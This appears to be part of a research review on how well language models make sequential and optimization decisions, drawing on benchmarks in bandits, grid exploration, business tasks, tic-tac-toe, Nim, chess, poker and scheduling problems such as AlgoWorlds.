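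Short tests can make the worse explorer look better. Over 100 rounds, GPT-4 with the basic prompt had a higher median reward than both UCB and the one set-up that explored properly. The runs that happened to settle on the best button early did very well, while UCB was still trying the other buttons. Over 500 rounds, the basic prompt fell well behind. Similarly, the two larger Gemma models had lower regret than UCB with 20 buttons and 50 rounds, because UCB spends the first 20 rounds pressing each button once. Schmied and colleagues call this an artifact of the short test. That is true if the aim is to predict long-run play, but for someone who has only 50 rounds, the models' choices were better.

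The defence therefore holds when few rounds remain relative to the number of options, or when one or two results nearly settle which option is best, but it doesn't explain every failure. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose 50 times which of two partners to delegate work to. UCB usually found the better partner and stayed with it. The language models committed to one partner within the first few rounds, and in many of the 30 runs it was the worse one.

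*Failing to Explore* (2026) compared models with simple programs that search for a while and then use what they have found. The programs did better than the models on every task, however many attempts were allowed. In one task, the player looks for the highest point of an unknown landscape by asking for the height at chosen spots. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, often found a hill early and used most of its remaining questions nearby. The top of that hill was a local optimum, and the model ran out of questions before it found the highest point.

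### Exploring a map

In most real tasks, an agent's actions determine what it can see next, and it often has to switch between searching (exploration) and using what it has found (exploitation). In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) devised a way to distinguish exploration errors from exploitation errors using only the agent's moves. Their agent walks around a grid and learns what a cell contains only by entering it. Some cells hold subtasks, and the agent must complete some subtasks before others. The subtasks have random four-character names, so general knowledge doesn't help.

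At each step, the useful destinations are the unvisited cells the agent knows it can reach and the subtasks that it has found and could now complete. The situation determines what the agent should be doing:

| Situation | Useful behaviour |
|---|---|
| No known subtask is ready | Explore |
| The final goal is ready | Exploit |
| Other subtasks are ready and no known cell is left to explore | Exploit |
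| Other subtasks are ready and there are still cells to explore | Either |

A move is an error if it neither reaches a useful destination nor brings the agent closer to one. This test alone would miss an agent that moves back and forth between two destinations, since every step approaches one of them. The method therefore also flags an agent that, without making progress, walks in a loop over known ground or uses the same cell or passage a third time. An error counts as an exploration error if the situation calls for exploring, an exploitation error if it calls for exploiting, and both if either would do.

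This approach needs no reference strategy, but it detects only moves that no sensible strategy would include, so an agent can make no errors and still take a longer route than necessary.

When Park and colleagues tested 13 models in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal on every map. This doesn't show that either model played optimally, since agents could take up to three times as many steps as there were open cells. Exploration error, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for about 95% of the variation in success among the models, and exploitation error for less than 1%. This is partly due to the task's design, since an agent that never finds a necessary subtask can't finish. In the second half of a run, Claude Opus 4.6 tended to head straight for a known goal, while Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to pass through new cells on the way, even when both routes were equally long.

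Small changes to the prompt made a large difference for weaker models. One sentence telling GPT-4.1 to prioritize exploration raised its success rate from 63% to 80%, while one prioritizing exploitation lowered it to 50%. An automatic summary of visited cells, unvisited cells and available subtasks raised the rate to 93%. The same summary raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate from 52% to 89% and cut its exploration error from 0.172 to 0.030. The models could have worked out everything in the summary from earlier messages, so much of their apparent reluctance to explore was trouble keeping track of where they had been.

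Newer models have the same problem. *MNIST-PRO* (August 2026) tests agents that search a canvas they can see only in part. GPT-5.6 Terra covered 71% of the canvas when it had all its past views, and 81% when it had a grid map instead. On a harder level, 46% of its moves returned to places it had already visited, even with the map. On the easier level, the map cut Gemini 3.6 Flash's share of such moves from 16% to 6%.

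### Buying, scheduling and pricing by trial and error

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, tested eight models released between May 2024 and November 2025 on three business tasks. Each model had 100 attempts per problem and could write notes to itself between attempts. It had to learn how the environment worked from the results, but the researchers could score it against a known best answer. At the hardest level, the tasks were as follows:

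- In procurement, the agent spends a budget on bundles of 100 products without knowing how useful each one is. After each attempt, it learns how many workers its purchases would support. The score is the result of its best plan divided by that of the optimal plan.
- In scheduling, it assigns 50 workers to 50 tasks without knowing who suits what. The feedback names up to five conflicts, each a worker and a task that would both be better off with each other than with their current partners. The score is 100 if the final assignment has no conflicts and about 0 if it is no better than a random one.
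- In pricing, it sets prices for ten products while demand shifts in a regular pattern. The score is its profit over the last 50 periods as a share of the highest possible profit.

| Model | Procurement | Scheduling | Pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35.5 | 16.1 | 39.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.6 | 36.3 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o | 9.0 | 3.2 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.6 | 10.9 | 66.8 |
| o4-mini | 60.9 | 19.8 | 49.4 |
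| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0 | 45.7 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5 | 75.6 | 90.5 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 |

The first three models date from 2024 and the rest from 2025. A straight line fitted to the scores rises by 41 points a year in procurement, 50 in scheduling and 18 in pricing. Gemini 3 Pro Preview found the exact optimum in 8 of the 12 hardest procurement problems, so by the end of 2025 the claim that models settle for a merely good plan was largely out of date for that task. In pricing, where scores rose most slowly, an agent can't find a good answer once and keep it, because the best prices keep changing. Even with a single product, GPT-5 was much worse than Gemini 3 Pro Preview at adjusting its price to the changing market.

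The models' notes suggest that procurement results differed partly because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often adjusted their plans a little at a time, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview exchanged many units of one product for many of another. Small adjustments can leave a plan stuck at a local optimum, as in the four-period firm. But local changes can also work well. In scheduling, a simple program that repairs one randomly chosen conflict at a time scored 76.0, higher than six of the eight models.

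A model can score higher without exploring better. Fish and colleagues also measured the share of a model's purchase plans that were new. Newer reasoning models tried more new plans, but across procurement and scheduling there was no consistent link between exploring more and scoring higher. Procurement also requires arithmetic to keep a plan within budget, and reasoning models were better at that. When the researchers told Gemini 1.5 Pro that it had 100 attempts and that only its best plan would count, it did not consistently explore more, so a lack of that information does not explain its limited exploration.

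Trying more options can be a mistake when each result is unreliable. In October 2026, Karim and Keon (*Explore or Confirm?*) gave five models a fixed budget of simulated laboratory tests. Each reading was noisy, so a high value could mean a good candidate or a lucky measurement. Three models spent most of the budget retesting candidates they had already measured. On an artificial set of candidates, another model relied too much on single readings, and all five made a worse final choice than a basic scripted strategy did. The models that retested too much had run short of new candidates worth trying. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced the retesting, and it led two of them to much better choices on data from real proteins.

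## Do models choose the best move in games whose best play can be computed?

In a small enough game, a computer can work out the best move in every position. The usual method, *minimax*, works backwards from the end of the game, as the Bellman equation does, but assumes the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the player. An evaluator can then mark each move right or wrong, regardless of the game's result.

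In games such as tic-tac-toe, the model also has the full rules and the complete board position. There is no further information to discover, so too little exploration can't explain its mistakes.

### Tic-tac-toe and Nim

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, August 2026) tested nine models in 100 games each of tic-tac-toe and Nim against a perfect opponent, with the models moving first in half of them.

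In Nim, players take turns removing any number of stones from one pile. In this version, whoever takes the last stone loses, and the piles start at 1, 3, 5 and 7. The winning rule is to write the piles in binary and leave an even number of ones in every column. At the start every column is already even, so the first player loses against perfect play. Suppose the first player takes two stones from the pile of 7:

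| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Only the twos column is odd. Taking two stones from the pile of 3 makes that column even and leaves 1, 1, 5 and 5. Of the 14 available moves, only this one wins. The rule has one exception: a player whose move will leave only piles of one stone should leave an odd number of them. With piles of 1, 1 and 5, for example, the right move is to take four stones from the pile of 5.

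| Tier | Model | Tic-tac-toe, best moves | Tic-tac-toe, games lost | Nim, best moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 22 | 95.5% |
| Efficient | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 9 | 100% |
| Efficient | GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 12 | 98.0% |
| Intermediate | GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 16 | 99.3% |
| Intermediate | Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 1 | 100% |
| Intermediate | Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 10 | 100% |
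| Frontier | GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 4 | 100% |
| Frontier | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Frontier | GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 9 | 100% |

GPT-5 nano forfeited another two games of tic-tac-toe, and GPT-OSS another eight, by failing to give a legal move. The frontier models won every game of Nim that could be won. Rada and Lisý suggest that Nim is easier because a short calculation gives the answer, while tic-tac-toe requires the model to spot threats on a board.

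The percentages exclude positions in which every move was equally good. Only about two decisions per game of tic-tac-toe remain, which is why GLM-5.2 could choose correctly 95.7% of the time and still lose nine games. A player with the same accuracy would make 20 such decisions without a mistake only about 42% of the time.

Both games are famous, so a model might remember good moves. To test this, Rada and Lisý disguised tic-tac-toe. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers, and a player wins by holding three numbers with the right sum. The winning sets correspond exactly to the lines on the board. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of its reasoning summaries for the hardest number version, yet chose a best move 99.1% of the time. When the same game was presented as a story about crossing a river, its rate fell to 70.3%, and Qwen 3.5's fell from 94.9% to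 72.1%. Rada and Lisý say the disguises left performance largely unchanged, which is fair for the frontier models, since they stayed above 93% throughout, but not for these two.

GPT-5 mini chose a best move in tic-tac-toe 75.8% of the time at low reasoning effort and 92.2% at high effort, where it wrote about five times as much text.

### Connect Four

In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns, and the first to line up four wins. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each played ten games against *Monte Carlo tree search*, a strong but fallible program that estimates the value of moves by playing out thousands of random continuations. None of them won a game. They made an average of 10.9, 13.9 and 6.2 moves per game, respectively, while a perfectly played game lasts 41 moves, or about 20 per player. Each model had won all ten of its games against an opponent that moved at random.

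Each model played only ten games, so its true win rate could be as high as 28%. The models also moved second in half the games, and the second player loses Connect Four against perfect play. Rada and Lisý conclude from the short games that the models went wrong in the opening. But a player can also lose quickly by overlooking a single threat, and here they scored only the results, not the moves. Scoring the moves should be feasible, because a public solver gives the exact outcome of any position and the number of moves needed to reach it. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026), a study of game-playing programs, uses this solver.

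*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) provides some evidence about how models look ahead in a similar game, four-in-a-row, where pieces can go on any free square. The researchers held a tournament, used GPT-5 to convert 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 models into trees of the moves considered, and concluded that the planning was myopic.

The Connect Four result may not hold for the newest models. Frontier models could barely win the card game Slay the Spire a few months before *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reported win rates above 90% at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

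### What a memory of past games changed

Rada and Lisý also gave GPT-5 nano a memory of its own tic-tac-toe games, without changing the model itself. After each game, the model reviews every move and judges whether it was sound at the time. After every 20 games, it condenses the reviews into about 20 general rules. Before each move, the harness adds these rules and the eight most similar past cases to the prompt.

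The reviews are a rough substitute for per-decision loss. A simpler memory labels every move in a lost game as bad, including the good ones. After 100 practice games at medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 nano with the simpler memory drew 81.8% of its games against the perfect opponent, against which a draw is the best possible result. It drew 82.6% with reviews alone and 86.8% with reviews and rules.

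The model had drawn only 76% at high effort without memory, but that comparison overstates memory's contribution because the new agent also split each decision into planning and execution steps. The 5-point gain over the simpler memory is a cleaner comparison, though it comes from one small model in a game with few positions, where remembered cases are unusually likely to recur.

Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three larger models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, were the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a much more complicated board game. The game's best strategy isn't known, so the improvement doesn't show how close the models came to it.

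### Chess, with a strong program as the judge

Chess is too large to solve, so researchers judge moves with Stockfish, a program that plays far better than any human. It gives the loss from each move in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 new positions in which Stockfish finds a single best move. When the test came out in December 2025, the best model solved fewer than 40%. Five people, most of them strong club players or better, tried about 20 puzzles each, and the top two solved 75%.

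A single model's skill also varied by type of puzzle. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), GPT-5 solved 100% of puzzles about back-rank mates, a standard pattern for trapping the king, but 68% of those requiring a defensive move. Every score is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 puzzles per type, so small differences could be due to chance.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used Stockfish to find when models fell behind in chess games. Ten models from early 2026 each played 40 games against every other model. Their positions were about equal in the opening, then Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash pulled ahead while DeepSeek V3.2 and the Claude 4.5 models steadily lost ground. The weaker models also attempted more illegal moves later in the game.

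One possible reason is that openings repeat from game to game, while later positions are usually new. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) offers some support. Across the models tested, the average loss per move was 4.75 times as high in less familiar positions as in familiar ones, and 7.79 times as high in the least familiar. This looks quite different from the disguised tic-tac-toe results, but the models played chess at their lowest reasoning setting, and chess is a far larger game. The averages also count each illegal move as a loss of ten pawns, so they don't measure judgement alone.

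### Poker, with an equilibrium as the reference

In poker, a player who always bets with good cards and folds with bad ones reveals how good their cards are. An equilibrium strategy therefore mixes its actions, and in many situations two or more of them are equally good. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake. A *value mistake* is an action that the equilibrium never uses and that loses money even against an equilibrium player. A *frequency mistake* is choosing an acceptable action too often or too rarely, like playing rock every time in rock-paper-scissors.

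Provost and colleagues, who work for the poker training company GTO Wizard, tested models against the company's near-equilibrium program. Each model played 5,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em in early 2026, and the scores include a correction for luck. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) later reported results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and for models that received expert advice during play. Losses are in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.

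| Player | Big blinds lost per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with expert rules | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with expert rules | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.8 |
| Folding every hand | 64.6 |
| GPT-4 | 136.2 |
| Random play | 284.9 |

GPT-4, released in 2023, would have done better by folding every hand. By 2026 the best models did much better, but a loss of 13 is still large in a game where strong professionals typically win about 5. The table probably also understates the models' weaknesses, because the program doesn't adapt to its opponent and so punishes only value mistakes, not predictable play. GPT-5.3, for example, re-raised before the shared cards appeared only when it had the very best hands, so an observant opponent could fold to those re-raises.

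Some losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 got its own hand wrong about 2% of the time, usually by confusing cards of the same suit with cards of different suits. Li and colleagues describe a worse case in which Claude Opus 4.6 held three fours but reasoned as if it had a king and a queen with no pair.

They attribute much of the remaining loss to a form of the knowing-doing gap, in which a model can explain each principle of poker but applies the wrong one to the hand it is playing. Their harness, which classifies the situation, retrieves the experts' advice for it and narrows the choice of actions, cut losses by 49–61%. But the harness also gives the model the type of hand it has, so part of the improvement may come from the model misreading its hand less often.

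Skill at one game didn't carry over to another. In tournaments run by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first at chess but lost 15 big blinds per 100 hands at poker. GPT-5.2 won the most at poker, 47 big blinds per 100 hands, but came fourth at chess. The models played poker against other language models, so their winnings don't measure how close their play was to an equilibrium.

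### Do small models act on what they say they believe?

The remaining two studies tested small or low-cost models, so they can't show how frontier models would do. In November 2026, Kingston and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo, which have 12 to 14 billion parameters. The models made over a million decisions in five small games with hidden information: two simplified forms of poker, the bidding game Goofspiel, Liar's Dice and the board game Dark Hex. The researchers compared the models' play with an equilibrium computed with CFR+, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts a strategy to reduce its regret.

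They scored eight properties. Three are whether play stays the same when only the labels change, whether it stays the same when all payoffs are rescaled, and whether it improves against a familiar opponent. The other five are suitable randomness, well-calibrated beliefs, sound play in unusual positions, paying for information when it is worth the cost, and the link between evidence, belief and action.

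To measure that last property, Kingston and colleagues asked each model for the probabilities of the opponent's possible hidden cards or pieces. On average, the answers were 0.250 to 0.288 away from the equilibrium probabilities, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For example, if the right odds are 75 to 25, a belief of 50 to 50 is 0.25 away. The models did better than treating all possibilities as equally likely, which scored about 0.35. But a player who kept the starting odds and ignored everything the opponent did would have scored 0.17 to 0.23, better than any of the models.

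The models' actions were best responses to their own stated beliefs 39–53% of the time, compared with 36–38% for random actions. In the combinations of game and opponent where a model mostly adjusted its actions to the situation, Qwen was 19 percentage points above chance, Mistral was 17 points above, and OLMo was 4 points below.

Sometimes a model didn't adjust its play to the situation at all. Kingston and colleagues found 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which the equilibrium action depended on the situation. In 10 of them, the model always chose the same action when it had the same options from the same seat. In 8 it always adjusted, and in 20 it adjusted only some of the time. Mistral adjusted fully against three of four opponents in Kuhn poker, but never in Leduc poker, which adds a shared card and a second round of betting.

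These patterns changed with the prompt and with how the models generated text, so they aren't fixed traits of the models. An earlier version of the prompt nearly reversed the results for Kuhn poker, with Mistral never adjusting and OLMo mostly doing so. Adding a little randomness to text generation cut the number of completely unresponsive combinations from 16 to 5 out of 46. Some of the 46 are combinations where the equilibrium strategy doesn't vary either.

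The gap between the models' beliefs and actions is also hard to interpret. The models gave their beliefs and actions in separate replies, and only the belief prompt described the opponent as unexploitable, so a model may have assumed a different kind of opponent when it acted.

### Legal moves that lose to random play

For *Legal Is Not Good*, Lucca (2026) wrote a new strategy game in November 2026 so that no model could have seen it in training. Two players expand across an island, collect resources and fight over cities. The game's best play is unknown, so Lucca compared the models with simple programs. He published his predictions before the test games, including one that small models restricted to legal moves would beat random play.

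Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B did not choose the best moves. Against a random player, Llama won 5 of 50 games, lost 37 and drew 8, while Ministral won 1 and lost 47. When the models could answer freely, 98% of their moves were invalid. Giving them a list of legal moves eliminated the invalid moves, but they still played worse than chance.

Part of the reason was passivity. Llama took 0.9 actions per turn before passing and Ministral took 0.4, compared with 2.8 for the random player, so they left units idle and money unspent. Passivity can't be the whole explanation, because a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model took 2.7 actions per turn and still failed to beat random play. "End turn" was always the last option on the list, so Lucca also tried shuffling the order. With the options shuffled, a locally run copy of Llama won 9 games and lost 20, and Qwen won 11 and lost 28.

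Even a program that looked one step ahead, trying every legal action and taking the one with the best immediate evaluation, lost 69% of its games to a fixed list of priorities a few lines long. Nimble, a commercial model built to pick from a list of options, did much better than the small language models. It won all 50 games against the random player and 20 of 50 against the priority list.

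## Given enough information, do models reach the best overall decision?

Unlike a chess player, who can see the whole position, someone who dispatches delivery vans first has to collect the facts from contracts, price lists and job sheets, and then make one decision based on all of them. An agent can fail at either stage, and in August 2026 Xu and colleagues measured the two separately using AlgoWorlds, their set of optimization problems. Most of the models they tested collected the facts they needed and followed the rules, but even the best one missed the optimal decision in more than 60% of runs.

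### One decision from scattered facts

AlgoWorlds has 120 hidden problems in ten families, such as assigning jobs to vehicles, choosing sites for stations and arranging machines in a row. Each family has three problems at each of four difficulty levels. The agent gets a description of the decision and a set of tools, each of which reveals part of the data. Every tool call uses part of the agent's budget, which is enough to learn everything relevant but not to make every possible call. The agent then submits one decision, which it can't revise.

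In one problem, the agent assigns 14 jobs to five vehicles and has a budget of 97 units for requests. Looking up a job's size uses 1 unit, a vehicle's fixed charge 4, and a vehicle's route prices 3. Looking up all of these, plus the vehicles' capacities for 2 units in total, takes 51 units. Making every possible request would take 401. The agent can use another 5 units to check the total cost of one complete plan before it submits.

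Each problem comes in two versions, for a total of 240 tasks. In the direct version, a single record might give the price of job 1 on vehicle 1. In the other version, one record links vehicle 1 to a shift and another gives the price of job 1 on that shift, so the agent has to combine the two.

Xu and colleagues report four main measures:

- *Feasibility* is the share of runs that end in a feasible solution.
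- *Exact optimality* is the share that end in the proven optimum.
- *Reference utility* is a normalized score from 0 to 100, with a fixed suboptimal decision as the floor. Infeasible decisions also get 0.
- *Information sufficiency* is the share of runs in which the tools' responses contained a full set of facts known to be enough to reconstruct the hidden problem.

Seven models each attempted every task three times with reasoning enabled. All figures in the table are percentages except reference utility. The last two columns cover only the runs with sufficient information.

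| Model | Sufficient information | Feasible | Optimal | Reference utility | Informed runs: optimal | Informed runs: feasible, not optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.5 | 96.3 | 38.6 | 73.1 | 36.3 | 59.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.9 | 97.5 | 38.2 | 75.0 | 41.6 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.4 | 92.1 | 32.4 | 67.2 | 33.9 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.7 | 87.8 | 26.4 | 54.1 | 29.2 | 59.8 |
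| GLM 5.2 | 83.3 | 64.6 | 24.9 | 35.5 | 26.0 | 40.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.6 | 83.9 | 16.1 | 28.5 | 17.8 | 69.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9 | 48.9 | 5.4 | 15.8 | 3.3 | 49.9 |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of optimal decisions, at 38.61%, although 96.25% of its decisions were feasible. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, at 38.2%, is too small to be meaningful, since Opus's rate varied from 33.3% to 42.1% over the three rounds. Sol had sufficient information in 89.86% of its runs but found the optimum in only 41.6% of those, barely above its overall rate, so missing information explains little of its shortfall.

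Bad luck doesn't explain Sol's failures either. Sol found the optimum in all three attempts on 81 of the 240 tasks and never found it on 135. Counting only its best attempt on each task would raise its success rate to only 44%.

Two of the weaker models had more basic problems. About half of Qwen 3.5 Plus's decisions broke a rule. GLM 5.2 submitted nothing in about a quarter of its runs and reached the limit of 255 tool calls almost as often.

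### When the cheapest van for each job costs more

Suppose a dispatcher has four jobs and three vans. Each van used costs a fixed 60, plus a charge for each job it does.

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Job 4 | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 2 jobs |
| Van B | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2 jobs |
| Van C | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 4 jobs |

If the dispatcher gives each job to its cheapest van, van A does jobs 1 and 2 and van B does jobs 3 and 4. The job charges come to 40 and the fixed costs to 120, for a total of 160. Van C isn't the cheapest for any job, but it can do all four for 60 plus one fixed cost of 60, a total of 120.

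The dispatcher won't get from the first plan to the second by making small corrections. Moving one job to van C raises the total to 225, because the firm then pays for three vans. Moving both of A's jobs gives 170, and moving any three jobs gives 175. Any plan with two or more vans costs at least 160, so the saving appears only when all four jobs move together.

The Fleet Dispatch family in AlgoWorlds has this structure, with more jobs and tighter limits. The best models usually found the optimum, Sol in 94.4% of runs and Opus in 87.5%. They did much worse on Transit Routing, in which the agent picks one leg for each stage of a journey. A route's cost is its total travel time plus a charge for each change of line, and the charge depends on which line follows which. In one run, Sol collected enough information and submitted a feasible route with less travel time than the optimal one, but its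 transfer charges were so high that the total cost was 63.3% above the optimum.

### Why some families were easy and others nearly impossible

Averages hide how much the results depended on the family.

| Family | Decision | Opus 4.8: optimal (%) | Sol: optimal (%) | Sol: reference utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basket Assembly | Tickets that cover every item exactly once | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
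| Station Siting | One of two sites in each zone | 97.2 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Fleet Dispatch | A vehicle for each job | 87.5 | 94.4 | 98.6 |
| Authorization Planning | A sequence of permitted packages | 62.5 | 72.2 | 75.6 |
| Migration Portfolio | One package per group, and what to activate for them | 22.2 | 6.9 | 67.2 |
| Series Portfolio | One of two lots for each title | 9.7 | 0.0 | 34.5 |
| Machine Layout | The order of machines in a row | 4.2 | 1.4 | 56.1 |
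| Evidence-Joined Routing | A path through a network | 2.8 | 0.0 | 45.2 |
| Sequential Matching | Pairs, made in a fixed order | 0.0 | 6.9 | 95.7 |
| Transit Routing | One leg per stage of a journey | 0.0 | 1.4 | 77.1 |

Computer scientists usually classify a problem by how fast the work of solving it grows with its size. By that standard, Basket Assembly is harder than Transit Routing, because its exact method has a worst case that grows exponentially, while the one for Transit Routing grows only polynomially. Yet Sol solved every Basket Assembly problem and almost no Transit Routing problems, which puts the two families at opposite ends of the table. Xu and colleagues also sized the problems so that the exact methods need a similar number of operations across families at each difficulty level. The amount of calculation therefore doesn't explain the difference in Sol's results.

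The reason for the large differences between families remains unknown. In Transit Routing, each leg carries a number, and the numbers on the chosen legs must add up to a total that leaves a set remainder after division. Changing one leg usually breaks this rule, which makes it hard to improve a route step by step. The rule alone does not seem to explain the differences, because Authorization Planning has the same kind of rule and Sol solved 72.2% of those tasks.

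The models probably used shortcuts that happen to find the optimum in some families and not in others. At the hardest level, the exact methods carry out more than 32 million operations, which is hundreds of times as many as at the easiest level and far too many for a model to write out as text. Yet Sol's rate of exact optimality fell only from 42.2% at the easiest level to 36.7% at the hardest, and it would probably have fallen much more if Sol had been working through an exact method. Sol's misses did get worse, since its reference utility fell from 87.8 to 61.7.

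Exact optimality is a strict test that doesn't distinguish small misses from large ones. In Sequential Matching, Sol almost never found the best decision but scored 95.7 on reference utility, so its typical answer was close to optimal. In Authorization Planning, the runs that missed the optimum averaged only about 12, so most were hardly better than the reference decision. The reference decision sets the floor of this normalized score, so a 95 is less impressive if that decision is terrible.

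### Having the facts and putting them together

Information sufficiency shows only that the tools' responses contained the necessary facts. A model could still miss the best plan by overlooking or forgetting a price, adding up a plan's cost wrongly, or comparing too few plans.

Each problem had two versions, direct and with an extra link through which the agent had to join records. Agents found the exact optimum less often with the extra link, by 0.6 to 6.4 percentage points depending on the model. The difference was clearly larger than chance for only two models, Sol (35.8%, against 40.6% in the direct version) and Claude Sonnet 5 (29.2% against 35.6%). The extra join therefore accounts for a small part of the difficulty, although the direct version also spreads its data over dozens of responses.

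Models also don't always need a full set of facts to find the optimum. Opus found it in about 47% of the runs in which it lacked a full set, a higher rate than in the runs in which it had one, probably because it stopped reading once it had enough information. In Basket Assembly, it collected only about 90% of the facts on average and still found every optimum. Comparing a model's informed and uninformed runs therefore doesn't show how much the extra information helped.

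AlgoWorlds leaves out much of what makes real decisions difficult, such as noisy data and changing prices. Its agents also couldn't run code or use an optimization program, a restriction that few firms would impose. Xu and colleagues say that such tools might raise the scores, but they didn't test this. The newest of the seven models came out in July 2026, and Anthropic has since released stronger ones.

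### Scheduling satellites with code

Access to code alone didn't close the gap for an earlier group of models. *AstroReason-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) tested six models on five kinds of space-mission scheduling. The agents could write and run Python scripts and had up to two hours for each case. No proven optimum was available, so the benchmark compared the agents with conventional programs.

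| Task | Measure | Best agent | Best conventional program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing antennas among space missions | Unmet requests, from 0 to 1 (lower is better) | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Revisiting targets on the ground | Average gap between visits (lower is better) | 18.8 hours | 13.7 hours |
| Photographing large regions | Area covered | 11% | 3% |
| Taking matching pairs of images | Targets covered | 18% | 0% |
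| Relaying signals between ground stations | Time connected | 7% | 0% |

The conventional programs won the first two tasks, in which a good schedule depends on trying many combinations. The comparison on antennas isn't quite fair, because the winning program had needed about 20 hours in earlier work. But *simulated annealing*, which won on revisits, had only about 20 minutes. This method makes random changes to a schedule and sometimes accepts a worse one, which lets it escape local optima.

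The agents did better where a step is valuable only in combination with another, like the first investment in the four-period firm. A pair of images is useful only if a satellite takes both, from suitable angles and close enough in time. A greedy scheduler that picked one image at a time completed no pairs. The more successful agents wrote scripts to search for valid pairs and scheduled both images together.

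Some failures came more from gathering too little information than from combining it badly. To photograph a region, an agent has to divide it into strips that line up with the satellites' paths, but agents typically laid out the strips without looking up the paths. In one such case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered none of the area. When Wang and colleagues switched on a planning mode and told it to think about how to divide the region, it covered 8%, still using general knowledge of orbits instead of looking up the actual paths. In the relay task, DeepSeek V3.2 searched for one satellite visible from both ground stations, found none and concluded that the task was impossible. Another model, Kat Coder Pro, passed the signal through a chain of satellites in two of its five cases.

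Most of the six models were cheap and fast, and each attempted only five cases per task. The results date from early 2026, and Wang and colleagues expected stronger models to do better.

### The same model with and without a way to calculate

*LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, 2026) included GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two best models on AlgoWorlds, in an August 2026 test. The test used standard problems from operations research, the study of how to run things like warehouses and queues efficiently. The prompt stated each problem in full, so the model had no facts to gather. It could run up to an hour of Python calculations but had no commercial solver.

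In one group of problems, a shop orders stock that arrives several periods later and loses any sale it can't fill. The best order depends on the stock in hand and what is already on order. On the six problems small enough to solve exactly, the costs of Sol's ordering policies were within 0.1% of the optimum. On six problems with longer delays, where the optimum couldn't be computed, Sol's policies cost 2.5–4.1% less than the best established policy, even after Baek had tuned that policy to each problem.

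Baek then repeated the six longer-delay problems without letting Sol run anything. Five of the six policies were now simple formulas that cost 3.5–13% more than the established policy. Sol had all the information both times, so the difference came from being able to calculate and test. This supports the view that Sol fell short on AlgoWorlds mainly because it failed to work out the best decision, though the problems are different and nobody has run the same comparison on AlgoWorlds.

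Another part of the experiment suggests that the model also chose a poor method. When Baek asked for one program to handle the whole class of problems, again without letting Sol run anything, the program beat the established policy on all six. Such a program can do its own search when someone runs it. The policies for single problems were also code, with up to 30 seconds for calculations at the start, so Sol could have included a search there too, but it mostly wrote a formula instead.

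Older models did worse even with code. On the small problems with known optima, solutions from GPT-5.1's general program cost 30–79% more than the optimum, and those from GPT-5.4's program cost 2–3% more. Sol came out less than eight months after GPT-5.1.

Results on other problems are similar. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini each wrote a program to choose cybersecurity measures for networks. Every solution the programs finished had the lowest possible risk, but ChatGPT's program ran out of time on one network and Gemini's on seven.

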